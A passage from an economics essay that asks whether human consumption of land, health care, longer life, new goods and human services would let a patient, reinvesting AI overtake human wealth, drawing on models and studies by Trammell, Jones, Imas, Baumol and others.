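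Whether they would change depends partly on whether other people can see their investments. Veblen thought that rivalry by itself would make people "industrious and frugal", but that among the rich the need to display wealth overwhelmed this effect. Wealth brought esteem only if its owner put it "in evidence", which in his day meant idleness, servants and expensive entertainment. Billionaires can now show their wealth without spending it, because published lists report it. The four Californian founders are famous for their wealth although they seem to consume less than 1% of it a year. This fits Trammell's claim, but it would also make sense if they mainly want control of their companies.

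Lists of billionaires show wealth less effectively when outsiders cannot tell what a fortune is worth. Trammell and Patel report that private firms now hold 19% of American corporate capital, up from 8% in 2000, and that such firms are harder for outsiders to value. If this continues, some owners may go back to buying yachts to show their wealth. These lists also do little to show the status of people in the middle of the wealth distribution. Frank points out that people mostly compare themselves with others nearby. The neighbours of the Dutch lottery winners, for example, bought cars.

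Trammell's mechanism also works only if tastes last. An investor's heirs may prefer monuments, and an investor who has already won may start building them. Humans could also fall behind by holding assets they admire. If they accepted a return of 8% in order to own football clubs and rocket companies while a patient AI earned 10%, their wealth relative to the AI's would halve in about 38 years, even if they consumed nothing.

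### Land, sunlight and natural places

People may want a valley or a forest for its own sake and never want a second one. But keeping it can still become more expensive. As the economy expands, machines need more land for solar panels and factories, so the land that people keep for themselves could earn more and more if they rented it out.

If humans own a valley and keep it as wilderness when a company would pay them 10 units a year to cover it with solar panels, they give up 10 units a year that they could have reinvested. They would be in the same position if they rented the valley out and then spent the money renting it back. Forgone rent therefore counts as consumption even though no money changes hands. National statisticians treat homeowners in a similar way, counting the rent that owners save as both income and consumption.

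If rents rise by 9% a year, the forgone rent grows from 10 units to about 740 in 50 years, although the valley is the same size and no more people walk in it. How far this sets humans back depends on whether they own it. Suppose they also have 1,000 units invested at a return of 10%. As owners, they can keep the valley while all of the 1,000 units compound as fast as a patient AI's wealth. They have given up only the price they could have got for the valley at the start. If investors expect rents to grow at a steady rate *g*, which must be below *r*, that price is

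price = first year's rent / (*r* − *g*)

With *g* at 5%, the valley is worth 200 units. With *g* at 9%, it is worth 1,000, as much as everything else they own, so selling it would have doubled what they could invest. The loss from keeping it is large but does not keep growing relative to the AI's wealth.

Tenants would fare worse. If an AI owned the valley and raised the rent by 9% a year, humans with 1,000 units would pay it 10% of their income forever. Their wealth would grow at 9%, and after 50 years the ratio of their wealth to the AI's would be at most 0.63 of its starting value and still falling. For people who spent the same 10% at first but wanted a fixed amount of machine-made goods, the ratio levelled off at 0.90 of its starting value. Wanting a limited amount of something is therefore not enough to close the consumption gap if its price rises almost as fast as people's wealth.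 A yearly tax on land value would put owners in much the same position as tenants, unless the revenue went to other humans who invested it.

Different kinds of scarce land would become expensive for different reasons. A patient AI that only wanted growth would bid for sunny plains and mineral deposits, but it would have no use for a sea view. It might buy a beach to rent to humans, but humans would still set the price by bidding against one another. If other humans own the beaches, most of what people pay for them stays among humans. By contrast, keeping a sunny plain as a nature reserve means giving up income that machines could have produced there.

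Land suitable for solar panels is cheap today. Trammell and Patel point out that the price of the median American house would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana, though they think land could eventually become much more valuable. The Earth receives roughly 10,000 times as much energy from the sun as people use. If energy use grew by 10% a year, it would reach that limit in less than a century, and machines would compete with farms and forests for light long before then. Moving the machines into space would ease both problems.

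People have found substitutes for scarce things in the past, which is somewhat reassuring. Trammell notes that farmers have learned to grow food on less and less land, and that mining makes up only 1.2% of American GDP. He also estimates that the Mona Lisa, the world's most valuable painting, would sell for about $900 million, which may be more than all its copies together but is less than *The Da Vinci Code* earned in cinemas. The company with the solar panels would probably accept a substitute for the valley, though someone who loves that particular valley may not. Substitutes would slow the growth of rents, and if rents grow much more slowly than wealth, the valley's rent becomes a shrinking share of income.

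### Lawsuits, security and armies

A lawyer is useful mainly if they are better than the other side's. Trammell calls such things contest goods, and his other examples are military equipment, cybersecurity and marketing. If AI makes legal work 100 times cheaper, both sides in a lawsuit can buy 100 times as much of it, and each may have the same chance of winning as before.

A simple model shows how much they would spend. Two sides compete for a prize worth *V* and spend *x* and *y*. The first side's chance of winning is

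*x*^*m* / (*x*^*m* + *y*^*m*)

where *m* measures how strongly spending affects the result. When each side chooses the best reply to the other, both spend *mV*/4. For a prize of 100 units, each spends 5 if *m* is 0.2, 25 if *m* is 1, and 50 if *m* is 2, in which case they use up the entire value of the prize between them. The price of a lawyer or a drone doesn't appear in the answer. If the prize is control of land, factories or a government, it becomes more valuable as the economy grows, and spending grows with it, even if everyone involved already has all the comforts they want.

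Trammell expects contests to differ in how they respond to abundance. Once both sides of a lawsuit have spent enough, the evidence may decide the case, and further spending would achieve almost nothing. Legal costs would then fall as a share of income. In war, luck sometimes saves the weaker side, but it may do so less often when forces are very large. If the bigger spender almost always wins, military spending could take a growing share of income.

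When two groups of humans fight each other, they use up human wealth, and a patient AI that stays out of the contest becomes richer relative to both. If the AI is the opponent, it has to spend too. Equal spending then takes a larger share of the poorer side's wealth, since 2 units are 0.2% of a fortune of 990 but 20% of a fortune of 10. Such a contest would at first favour humans, who own almost everything, but would favour the AI if it became richer than they were.

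A country that stopped paying for its defence and invested the money instead might lose everything it had invested. But if two equally armed sides could each verify that the other had halved its military spending, their odds in the model would stay the same, and both could invest the money they saved.

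## Expensive wants: longer life, new experiences and new inventions

Longer life is one of the wants most likely to absorb a large fortune, because people who have enough of everything else still die. Someone who gains almost nothing from a second yacht may still gain a great deal from ten more years of life.

### What another year is worth

Hall and Jones (2007), in *The Value of Life and the Rise in Health Spending*, use this idea to explain why health care took 5.2% of American resources in 1950 and 15.4% in 2000. In their simplest model, a person divides a fixed income between health care, *h*, and everything else, *c*. The benefit of a whole life is the number of years the person can expect to live multiplied by the benefit of one year. With a constant η above 1, the benefit of one year is

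*u*(*c*) = *b* − *c*^(1−η)/(η − 1)

Being dead counts as zero, and *b* is the most that a year of life can be worth. Economists can usually leave out a constant like *b* because it doesn't affect choices between more consumption and less. It matters here because it determines how much better being alive is than being dead.

Living 1% longer raises the benefit of a whole life by 1%. Consuming 1% more raises it by only 1/*v* per cent, where *v* is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. In the best plan, a dollar does as much good in either use, which gives

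*h*/*c* = ε*v*

Here ε (epsilon) is the percentage by which life expectancy rises when health spending rises by 1%.

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) puts *v* at about 6 for the average American, who consumes about $40,000 a year and whose year of life is worth about $250,000. With today's consumption set to 1, *b* is 7 and *v* is 7*c* − 1 if η is 2, while *v* is 6 plus the natural logarithm of *c* if η is 1. The table shows how the health share would change if ε stayed at 0.03, which gives a share of 15% at today's consumption.

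| Consumption apart from health care | *v* if η = 2 | Health share if η = 2 | *v* if η = 1 | Health share if η = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today's level | 6 | 15% | 6 | 15% |
| 10 times as much | 69 | 67% | 8.3 | 20% |
| 100 times as much | 699 | 95% | 10.6 | 24% |

With an η of 2, a year at today's living standard is worth 6, and no amount of consumption could raise that above 7. For someone with 40 years left, seven more years at today's standard would be worth slightly more than unlimited consumption for those 40 years. Jones finds that people with these tastes would accept about a 4% risk of human extinction in exchange for very fast growth in consumption. If AI also halved death rates, they would accept a risk of 25% or more, as he explains in SIEPR's *What point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise*.

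In reality ε would probably fall, because medicine has diminishing returns too. Hall and Jones argue that the best health share then depends on which falls faster, the value of extra consumption or the effect of extra health care. To find out, they built a fuller model with 20 age groups and fitted it to American data for 1950 to 2000. They assumed that better technology and higher spending explained two-thirds of the fall in death rates, leaving aside accidents and homicides. In most of their simulations, the best health share exceeds 30% by 2050. Their main version has an η of 2 and values the life of someone in their late thirties at $3 million, near the bottom of the published range. Other assumptions give shares between 23% and 45%. When η is barely above 1, the best share slowly declines, because the effect of extra care falls faster than the value of extra consumption.

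All this spending adds surprisingly little to life expectancy, which rises in the simulations from 76.9 years in 2000 to only about 81.5 by 2050. For the oldest people, 10% more health care improves health, measured as the inverse of the death rate, by only about 0.4%.

American health spending has since risen unevenly, from 15.5% of GDP in 2005 to 18.0% in 2024, according to KFF's *Hospital Spending Accounted for 40% of the Growth in National Health Spending*. CMS's *NHE Fact Sheet* puts 2024 spending at $15,474 per person. The share of GDP seemed to stabilise after 2010, according to Conversable Economist's *US Health Care Expenditures* (2025). It was 17.4% in 2018, jumped to 19.5% during the pandemic and was back down to 17.3% in 2022. The latest government projection, which CRFB's *National Health Expenditures Continue to Rise* summarises, is 20.6% in 2034.

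Hall and Jones measure health spending as a share of consumption plus government purchases, which together make up about 85% of GDP. Americans spend about 21% of that total on health, and a government forecast implies about 24% in 2034. If the share kept rising at that pace, it would reach about 29% in 2050, close to the optimal share in the model. The 2050 projection depends on the forecast being right, and the rise can stop for a decade, as it did in the 2010s.

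The model also describes what would be best for society, which people may not choose. Richer Americans do not spend a larger share of their income on health than poorer ones. Hall and Jones suspect that insurance hides the effect of income by limiting how much people can choose. Two studies that follow the value of life over time find that it rises about twice as fast as income, as an η of 2 would predict, but a comparison across many studies finds that it rises more slowly than income.

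The model's main weakness for the question of reinvestment is that nobody in it saves. A health share of 30% means 30% of what people consume, and they could pay for it by buying fewer cars, without touching their investments. But while high returns give people a reason to postpone buying a car, they give them little reason to postpone a treatment they need to stay alive.

Living longer also gives people a reason to save. Someone who does not care about heirs will discount the future by their yearly risk of death as well as by ρ. If ρ is 1% and the yearly risk of death is 2.5%, a person with an η of 1 consumes 3.5% of their wealth a year. If medicine cut the risk to 0.1%, they would consume 1.1%, not counting the cost of the medicine. With an η of 2 and a 30% return, the same cut in risk lowers consumption only from 16.8% of wealth to 15.6%. Longer lives would also delay the point at which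 heirs and foundations start spending the fortune.

### Whether longer life would stay expensive

A treatment may be very expensive to discover even if it costs almost nothing to make. Suppose researchers spend $10 trillion on a drug that stops some part of ageing, and robots can make each person's yearly supply for $100. If eight billion people split the research bill, each would pay $1,250 once. A trillionaire needs no more of the drug than anyone else, so it would hardly affect the share of income that the rich consume.

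The price could still be very high while a patent lasted, because a satiated person would give up nearly everything else to stay alive. If the patent's owner is human, most of that money is a transfer, but if the owner is a patient AI, the payments are a drain, perhaps a very large one.

After one such drug, people would want the next. *Life and Growth* (Jones 2013) models an economy that never runs out of ways to reduce the risk of death. Scientists look for ideas that either improve consumption or save lives, and workers make goods based on those ideas. A 1% increase in life-saving goods per person lowers the death rate by β%. As people get richer, there are fewer deaths left to prevent, but preventing each one becomes more valuable. If η is greater than 1 + β, the value rises faster than the number of deaths falls, and the share of scientists and workers employed in saving lives approaches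 100%. If η is smaller, the share approaches zero.

Jones roughly estimates β at 0.29, based on American death rates falling by 1.2% a year between 1960 and 2007 while health spending rose by 4.1% a year after inflation. This probably overstates the effect of health care, since people also smoked less and breathed cleaner air. A β of 0.29 puts the dividing line at an η of about 1.3, and most estimates of η are higher. The desire for longer life could absorb almost any fortune, because at this β each halving of the death rate requires about 11 times as many life-saving goods as before.

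Some evidence suggests that the shift has begun. Health accounted for about 7% of American research spending in 1960 and about 25% in 2007. In a group of eight rich countries, including the United States, health's share rose from 9% in 1991 to 16% in 2006. Jones acknowledges other possible explanations. For example, research may follow health spending, which may have grown for other reasons.

The result depends on the assumption that more spending always makes people a little safer. Hall and Jones note that if nobody could live past 100 whatever they spent, health spending would stop rising once people reached that limit. A cheap and complete cure for ageing might also end the increase, although accidents, murder and war would remain. People who no longer aged might therefore spend heavily on safety, including airbags and lifeguards, which Jones counts as life-saving goods.

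People would have less left to gain from reducing the risk of death, though. If ρ is 1% and the risk of death is one in a thousand a year, abolishing death adds only 10% to a person's expected years of life, after discounting. Someone who wanted nothing else might still spend most of their income to get part of that 10%, but anyone who also valued reinvestment would do better to reinvest the money.

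### Sixteen hours a day

Other pleasures take time. In the Forethought essay, Trammell cites the economist Gary Becker's 1965 point that people often give up more in time than in money when they consume something, because they could have spent that time consuming something else. Trammell says he would pay not to watch most films, including most of those he would somewhat enjoy. Appetite, stamina, alcohol tolerance and space at home also limit consumption.

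A person who is awake for 16 hours a day has 5,840 waking hours a year to enjoy things. If the four Californian founders each consume about $230 million a year, they each spend about $39,000 per waking hour. Someone with $200 billion who earned 30% a year and wanted to consume half of that return would have to spend about $5 million per waking hour. Reinvesting the other half would increase their wealth by 15% a year, so their hourly spending would have to double about every five years.

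It is hard to think of pleasures that cost so much. Recorded entertainment gets cheaper per person as its audience grows, so a $200 million film with 20 million viewers costs $10 per viewer. The same film made for one person would cost that person $200 million, but AI would make it much cheaper. For spending on pleasure to keep pace with wealth, the machine time and energy used in each hour of pleasure have to grow as fast as their prices fall. Private space travel might use enough of both for a while. People can also own things they rarely use, such as a dozen houses, or bid for things in fixed supply.

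People could buy more waking hours, but not many. If nobody needed sleep, everyone would have 24 waking hours a day instead of 16, a one-time gain of 50%. Trammell expects treatments that reduce the need for sleep, speed up metabolism or increase stamina to be among the things a rich society might spend heavily on.

The goods that fill these hours may also keep changing, so that the latest ones are always expensive. Trammell (2026), in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, observes that anyone can now open as many free digital copies of *The Canterbury Tales* as they like, so people spend their money on new books, which are still scarce. In one of his examples, the supply of food grows by 5% a year, and then someone invents the string quartet, whose supply grows by only 1% a year. People soon have plenty of food, so nearly all their spending moves to quartets. Measured economic growth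 falls towards 1%, even though everyone is better off than they would be with food alone.

Spending in such an economy can be very high while physical consumption stays modest, especially if new books are expensive only because a publisher controls the copies. In that case, as with the drug patent, who the owner is matters most.

### Faster minds, larger minds and copies

A person could also get past the 16-hour limit by altering their own mind. All the ways of doing this are speculative. The simplest to describe is running a human mind on a computer and speeding it up. At a thousand times normal speed, the mind would have a thousand years' worth of thoughts, books and conversations in one year, and could consume a thousand times as much entertainment.

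It is not obvious that this would be worth paying for. Mogensen argues in *Welfare and felt duration* that how long an experience feels does not matter in itself under any known account of what felt duration is. If he is right, a pleasant minute does not become a thousand times better just because it feels like most of a day. A faster mind could still finish more books, learn more languages and think of more things to want.

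The Forethought essay also mentions "experience size", Trammell's term for how much a mind experiences at once. A person with two working eyes sees more than a person with one, even if nothing looks brighter. An enlarged mind might have a wider field of sight, sound and feeling than any human has now. If doubling the size of an experience doubles both its value and the resources it takes, extra resources could keep adding just as much value.

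Copies would have the same effect for someone who counts what happens to their copies as happening to them. Suppose each copy costs 1 unit a year to run, and its benefit from consuming *C* units is 10(1 − e^(−*C*)). Without copies, a person with 100 units a year gets a benefit of at most 10. If they divide the 100 units among about 47 copies, each copy consumes about 1.15 units after running costs, and the total benefit is about 318. With 200 units, they get twice as many copies and twice the benefit. Every extra unit adds about 3.2, however rich they are, so η is effectively zero.

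With such a low η, a person like this does best by putting off spending for as long as *r* is above ρ. They would save like a patient AI for decades and start making copies when growth slowed. An unlimited want that can be postponed therefore threatens human wealth much less than an urgent one, such as the need for an expensive treatment to stay alive this year.

Real people might not wait, of course. They may doubt that they will still want a thousand copies in a century, or fear that someone will take the money first. Others would see a copy as a different person, and would get no more out of it than out of a twin. The copies might agree, and ask for their own share of the fortune. (Some people would want to create new minds for those minds' own sake, which is a different motive.)

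Expensive wants also wouldn't necessarily keep people striving. In *Deep Utopia* (2024), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines a world where machines do every job better than people can. Even leisure activities such as exercise and shopping lose their practical point, because people can have the results without the effort. Someone in that world could want a mind the size of a city and do no work to get it. Human wealth depends on whether the owners, or the advisers they trust, keep reinvesting in the meantime.

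People who can alter their own minds could also give themselves cheaper tastes. In an interview with Epoch AI, a research organisation, Trammell names "immortality pills" and wires that deliver intense joy to the brain as inventions that could revive the wish to consume. But such a wire might use less electricity than a lamp. If it satisfied its owner completely, it would be more desirable than any existing good and still leave nearly all their income unspent, though they might also lose interest in reinvesting that income.

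### Research on new goods

All these wants depend on things nobody has invented yet, so a rich society might spend more on inventing goods than on making them. Soft drinks are a modest example. Americans buy far more of them than they did a century ago, but the original Coca-Cola's share of sales fell from over 50% in 1940 to under 20% today. Companies found it more profitable to develop new drinks than to make more of the old ones.

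In the Forethought essay, Trammell argues that the share of resources going to research could rise towards 100%. Let *K* be everything people devote to consumer goods in a year, including research on new ones, and let *S* be the fraction that goes to research. The research determines *N*, the ceiling on the benefit people can get from goods. The rest of *K* makes the goods, so

benefit = *N*(1 − e^(−(1−*S*)*K*/*N*))

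Suppose that the ceiling, *N*, is the square root of the resources spent on research, so that doubling it takes four times as much research. The best share of *K* to spend on research is then about 32% if *K* is 1, 74% if *K* is 100, and 95% if *K* is 10,000. The share rises because large quantities of existing goods cannot make up for a lack of new ones, and new ones keep getting harder to find. If doubling the research always doubled the ceiling, the best share would be the same at any level of wealth.

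So it matters whether ideas are getting harder to find. Trammell told Epoch AI about a well-known 2020 study which found that, over the past century, research effort had to grow about three times as fast as the productivity it produced. *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) disagrees. It finds that American firms get more patents per unit of research than they used to, and that the link between patents and productivity has held fairly steady, but that firms with the same growth in patents now grow more slowly than they once did. If that is right, there is less reason for the research share to rise, although a patent count is a poor measure of how much better life can get.

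The economist James Bessen, whose work Trammell describes, argues that new research increasingly takes business from earlier inventions instead of adding to output. Trammell says that without Amazon, people might shop at Walmart and be only slightly worse off, yet winning those customers was worth billions of dollars in investment.

There is a limit to how fast research can absorb money. Trammell points out that however many engineers a company brings in to improve an assembly line, they can make only so much progress in five minutes. AI researchers who communicate better than humans could raise that limit, but a society whose income doubled every year might struggle to find enough useful research to spend it all on.

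The United States has counted research as investment in its official statistics since 2013. In a comparison of humans with a patient AI, only some research should count as reinvestment. If humans spend 10 units developing a cheaper solar panel, they get the resources back as energy, so the spending is reinvestment. Research on most new pleasures is consumption, even when it is profitable. If humans spend 10 units developing a new perfume, the company that owns the patent may earn 15 from its customers. But if those customers are human, the 15 units only move from one human to another, and humans as a group have a new perfume but don't get the 10 units back.

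Human research on better machines can also help a patient AI. If the design of the solar panel leaks, the AI gets the same higher return without having paid for the research. It would then grow richer relative to humans, even though they had consumed nothing.

Marginal Revolution's *Growth models and new goods* (2023) quotes the abstract of a paper in which Trammell argues that people may save a lot even if they soon tire of today's goods, because they expect to want money more when new products arrive. So even if people can benefit only so much from today's goods, they won't necessarily consume nearly everything, provided they expect new products to raise that limit fast enough. People who expect wonderful but expensive inventions should reinvest now and spend when the inventions arrive.

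### A megawatt for everyone

If human wants have a limit, even a very generous one, consumption would eventually take only a negligible share of the Sun's energy. People now use about 2,400 watts each on average, counting industry and transport as well as homes. Suppose everyone wanted a million watts, about 400 times as much. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, so a million watts could power 50,000 machines as efficient as brains.

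Eight billion people with a megawatt each would use 8 × 10^15 watts. The Sun gives off about 3.8 × 10^26 watts, so they would use about one part in 50 billion of its output. Even if humans owned only a millionth of the Sun's output, they would consume about 0.002% of what they owned and could reinvest the rest.

This is a strong argument about a distant future in which wants are bounded and humans still own a reasonable share of the wealth, but it does not show that they will keep that share until then. Until machines collect energy in space, a megawatt per person is a substantial amount, equal to about a twentieth of all the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

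Suppose humans start with 99% of all wealth and consume a constant share of their income until their consumption has risen 400-fold. After that, they want no more. A patient AI consumes nothing and earns the same return.

| Share of income consumed on the way | Years to reach a megawatt each, at a 10% return | Humans' eventual share of all wealth |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 67 | 98% |
| 25% | 80 | 91% |
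| 50% | 120 | 11% |

In all three cases humans eventually consume a vanishing fraction of their income, but in the last case they have lost most of the world's wealth by then. A higher return would not change the eventual shares, because people would reach the megawatt sooner but fall behind faster until then.

A want with no limit could eventually require more energy than the Sun produces. A person who started with one 20-watt copy of themselves and doubled the number of copies every year would need the Sun's entire output after 84 years.

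## Spending on human services when machine goods are cheap

Someone who has all the machine-made goods they want can still buy other people's time. Human work takes very little energy, since a human body runs on about 100 watts, but the supply hardly grows. There will never be more than about one human worker per person, however many robots there are. If people keep wanting human teachers, nurses and musicians, the price of an hour with one of them could rise as fast as their customers' wealth.

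### Baumol's cost disease

In *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth*, William Baumol (1967) explained why human services become more expensive even when nobody gets worse at providing them. He divided the economy into a sector such as manufacturing, where better machines and methods keep raising what a worker produces in an hour, and a sector such as teaching and live performance, where productivity hardly changes because customers are paying for the work itself. Someone who buys an air conditioner doesn't care how many hours of work went into it, but a half-hour horn quintet takes two and a half hours of labour, and the audience would object if the players tried to reduce that.

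Suppose each worker can make one chair or give one music lesson a day, so a chair and a lesson cost the same. Then better tools let a worker make ten chairs a day. Teachers would leave to make chairs if their wages didn't keep up, so their daily pay rises to the price of ten chairs. A lesson now costs as much as ten chairs, although a teacher still gives one a day. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease.

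How much people then spend on lessons depends on how badly they want them. If they insist on one lesson for every chair, about 91 of the 100 workers end up teaching, and lessons take 91% of spending instead of 50%. If they always spend half their income on lessons and half on chairs, 50 people keep teaching, and there are 50 lessons and 500 chairs. If they give up lessons as the price rises, hardly any teachers remain. Baumol saw examples of both extremes. He thought families would pay ever more for higher education. Tailored clothes, however, had already become a luxury with a tiny market, and stately homes took so much labour to run that even the wealthy no longer wanted them.

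When Baumol wrote, lessons needed human teachers because no machine could teach. If robots learn to teach as well as people do, lessons can become as cheap as manufactured goods. The cost disease would then persist only in services where customers prefer a human to an equally capable robot.

### Why a mild preference could be enough

In the Forethought essay, Trammell shows that this preference need not be strong to dominate spending. He adds human services, *L*, to his function for machine goods, *K*:

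*u* = 10(1 − e^(−*K*)) + (1 − e^(−*L*))

Human services can never add more than 1 to a person's utility, a tenth of the most that machine goods can add, so nobody in this economy needs them to live well. People divide their spending so that the last dollar spent on each good adds the same utility. Prices are therefore proportional to marginal utilities, which are 10e^(−*K*) for machine goods and e^(−*L*) for human services. The table assumes that each person gets one unit of human services while the quantity of machine goods grows.

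| Machine goods per person | Value of one more unit of machine goods | Value of one more unit of human services | Share of spending on human services |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.7 | 0.37 | 9% |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 20% |
| 5 | 0.067 | 0.37 | 52% |
| 10 | 0.00045 | 0.37 | 99% |

In the last row, people spend 99% of their budget on human services, which provide only 6% of their total benefit. Machine goods provide the other 94%. Like tap water, they are essential but cost very little.

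Human services are also a luxury under this function. In an economy with five units of machine goods per person, someone with less than 38% of the average budget buys no human services. As a person's budget grows without limit, the share they spend on human services approaches about five-sixths.

### Would people really pay for a human?

Imas thinks people would still spend money on human services if machine goods were cheap. In *What will be scarce?*, Imas calls these services the relational sector and includes childcare, therapy, hospitality and the arts. A human may do only a small part of the job. In the conversation with Patel, Imas imagines a medical service in which a doctor delivers the diagnosis and supports the patient in person, and machines do everything else.

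Imas opens with the example of Starbucks. Machines can easily make coffee, and the company spent several years automating its cafés and running them with fewer workers. It then decided this had been a mistake, and is now hiring more baristas per café and undoing some of the automation. Its chief executive, Brian Niccol, said customers stayed longer because of handwritten notes on cups, ceramic cups and better seats. This shows that customers like a pleasant café, but it is weak evidence of how much they would pay for the barista, because a robot can also serve coffee in a ceramic cup.

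Imas also relies on the history of what people buy as they get richer. In *Structural Change with Long-run Income and Price Effects*, Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri (2021) modeled how spending moves from farm products to manufactured goods and then to services. According to Imas, they attribute over 75% of this shift to rising incomes and about a quarter to changing prices. Rich households today show a similar pattern. In 2022 the richest fifth of American households spent 4.3 times as much as the poorest fifth overall, but the ratio was much larger for restaurant meals, entertainment and education.

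Humans cook, teach and nurse today mainly because machines can't yet do these jobs well, so all these figures mix demand for the service itself with demand for human company. Imas told Patel that nobody has collected the data that would separate the two. Researchers would have to ask customers what they would pay for the same service with and without the human.

In an experiment Imas ran with Kristof Madarasz, people were willing to pay roughly twice as much for a product when they learned that a random group of others would not be allowed to have it. The buyers were anonymous, so they weren't showing off. Imas concludes that people enjoy having what others want and can't get.

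Imas and Graelin Mandel then tested whether AI weakens this effect. People bid real money for a physical art print. Some learned that a person had made it, others that AI had been involved. The researchers also varied whether the print was the only copy or one of many (500, in the version Imas described to Patel). Being the only copy raised the human-made print's value by 44% but the AI print's by only 21%. Two months later, Imas told Patel that the number of copies made no difference to the AI print, which doesn't match the 21%. Either way, bidders seem to have treated AI art as something anyone could reproduce, however few copies existed.

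In *Creative destruction*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) looked for a preference for human work and found none. Participants designed simple computer games with the help of an AI coding agent, while an AI model designed others on its own from a single prompt. Other participants then bid real money to play them. In the first study, they offered an average of 47 cents for the AI's games and 37 cents for the human-designed ones. The AI's games also beat those of 180 creative professionals, including game developers and graphic designers.

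Buyers seemed to care little whether a human or an AI had designed a game. Across the studies, they offered 6.8 cents more for the AI's games when they didn't know who had designed them and 6.0 cents more when they did, a difference well within chance. Buyers who saw labels naming the designer had noticed them, since they later recalled them correctly for 93% of games. They also needed the labels, because buyers without them could not tell the two kinds of game apart. Telling buyers that the human designer would receive their money made no difference either.

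Many other studies do find that people prefer human work, but most of them ask for opinions. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) reviews experiments in which people liked the same painting or music less after hearing that a machine had made it. *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* reports the same effect for creative writing in 16 experiments with 27,491 participants, and none of the remedies tested removed it. In the survey behind *Struggle Premium* (2026), 72.9% of respondents said they would pay more for human-made creative work, but they did not actually have to pay, as the buyers of the computer games did.

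The art print results are harder to dismiss, because those buyers paid too. The two experiments may be consistent, because a computer game is more like a print with 500 copies than a unique one. The games' human designers had also used AI, and the buyers never met them. Conlon and Schwardmann accept that people might pay more for the work of someone they knew, and that their results may not extend to famous musicians or authors. If this explanation is right, a human label adds little to what people will pay for things that can be copied, and the preference for human work matters mostly for unique objects and in-person services.

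Neither experiment can show how the preference changes with wealth. For human services to make up most spending, people a thousand times richer would have to pay roughly a thousand times more for an hour of someone's time, far more than the 44% premium on a print.

### The robot nanny

Carl Shulman, who has long studied how an economy run by AI might work, doubts that people would insist on a human even for childcare. In an interview published as *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)* (Wiblin and Harris, 2024), he argues that a robot could provide what parents want from a nanny. It could look after the child day and night, whereas human nannies would have to work in shifts and pass on what they knew at each handover. It could be as funny and perceptive as the best teacher alive and draw on experience with millions of other children. It would never lose its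 temper when the parents were out, and it could give expert medical care in an emergency. Parents could also choose how attached to it their child became.

Shulman argues that if incomes are fairly equal, someone who wants an hour of human care has to work about an hour for somebody else to pay for it. He told Wiblin that most people would not spend all day and night looking after another family's child so that a human could look after their own, when a far better robot cost almost nothing.

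This argument is weaker if incomes are very unequal. An owner of capital can pay a nanny out of dividends without working, and a nanny who owns nothing may need the money. Some of the demand for human services in an AI economy could therefore come from inequality. If everyone owned enough capital to live well, nannies would ask for much higher wages, and the parents in Shulman's example would have more reason to choose the robot.

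People may also get human company without paying for it. Baumol expected amateurs to take over some activities that had become too expensive, as they already had in much of theatre, music and cooking. People without jobs would have time to play music for their friends. They could then want human company very much and still spend very little on it.

### Why the human share could still fall

Imas and Trammell disagree less than they seem to. Imas expects human services to remain a substantial part of the economy, but accepts that labour's share of total income may shrink. Trammell thinks labour's share will probably approach zero in the very long run, despite his own example.

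His first reason is that human time is only one of many things in limited supply. People also compete for beaches, historical artefacts, patented products and cleared flight paths for private jets. The formula allows the money to go to the owners of these things rather than to people selling their time. Spending on performers also starts from a small base, since arts, entertainment and recreation make up 1.1% of American GDP, and wages in that industry make up less than 0.6% of GDP.

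The second reason is that many human services take up the customer's time as well, which is also limited. Trammell illustrates this with a different function, in which *L* is the fraction of a person's time that they spend with a human:

*u* = (1 − *L*)*N*(1 − e^(−*K*)) + *L*

Here *N* measures the quality of machine-made goods. A whole day with humans is worth 1, and a whole day with machine-made goods is worth *N*(1 − e^(−*K*)). If *N* is 2 and *K* is 5, the day with machine-made goods is worth 1.99, so the person wouldn't spend an hour with a human even if it were free. Trammell compares this to riding a horse to work, which is so slow and bumpy that most people wouldn't go back to it even for free.

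But people can sometimes enjoy machine goods and human company together. Someone can watch a machine-made film with a human friend, and the friend may make the film better. Trammell replies that once robots are indistinguishable from people in everything they do, better technology should improve an evening with a robot at least as much as one with a human friend. That seems right for someone who wants entertainment, but it is less clear for someone who wants to matter to another person.

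Trammell puts the most stress on the reason behind his Mongolian example, in which new inventions kept people from spending all their money on songs. He also applies it to soft drinks. If the supply of Coca-Cola stayed fixed while the supply of 7Up kept growing, people would soon have more 7Up than they wanted, and Coke would take a growing share of their soda spending. Coca-Cola is in an even stronger position than human workers, because a single company can limit the supply to whatever earns it the most. Yet the original drink lost most of its market share because its rivals invented new drinks instead of just making more 7Up. Machines could similarly reduce the share of spending that goes to human services by providing thousands of new things to enjoy that don't imitate humans.

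Historical data on wages give this some support. Hubmer (2023), in *The Race Between Preferences and Technology*, combined American household surveys with estimates of how much labour goes into each product along its supply chain, and found that richer households spend a larger share of their budgets on labour-intensive products. Economic growth by itself should therefore raise labour's share of income. But equipment also became cheaper, and companies used it to replace workers. According to Hubmer's 2018 working paper, the two effects cancelled out until the early 1980s. After that, the price of equipment relative to consumer goods fell by about 6% a year, compared with 3% before, and labour's share declined.

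Trammell takes this to mean that people kept finding new uses for capital faster than their rising incomes shifted their spending towards labour. Hubmer's figures show that technology can have the larger effect. But they include all labour, even factory and warehouse work that customers never see, so they don't measure how much people value a service because a human provides it.

Imas interprets the history differently, arguing that factories put weavers and carpenters out of business because most households were poor and a machine-made shirt kept them just as warm. Once everyone can afford machine-made goods, people may start to care who made the things they buy. He points to billionaires, who buy handmade clothes and original art and hire people to prepare their food.

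Trammell replied in the comments that the rich have spent more than the poor on human services since the Dark Ages. People today are hundreds of times richer than people were then, yet they spend close to nothing on human performers because they now have so many other things to buy. Studying someone with 40 times the average income in medieval England would not have helped predict what an American with $40,000 a year would buy.

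Trammell has the stronger argument about performers. But machines have never been able to replace a nurse or a teacher completely, so we can't tell from history how much people would pay to keep a human one.

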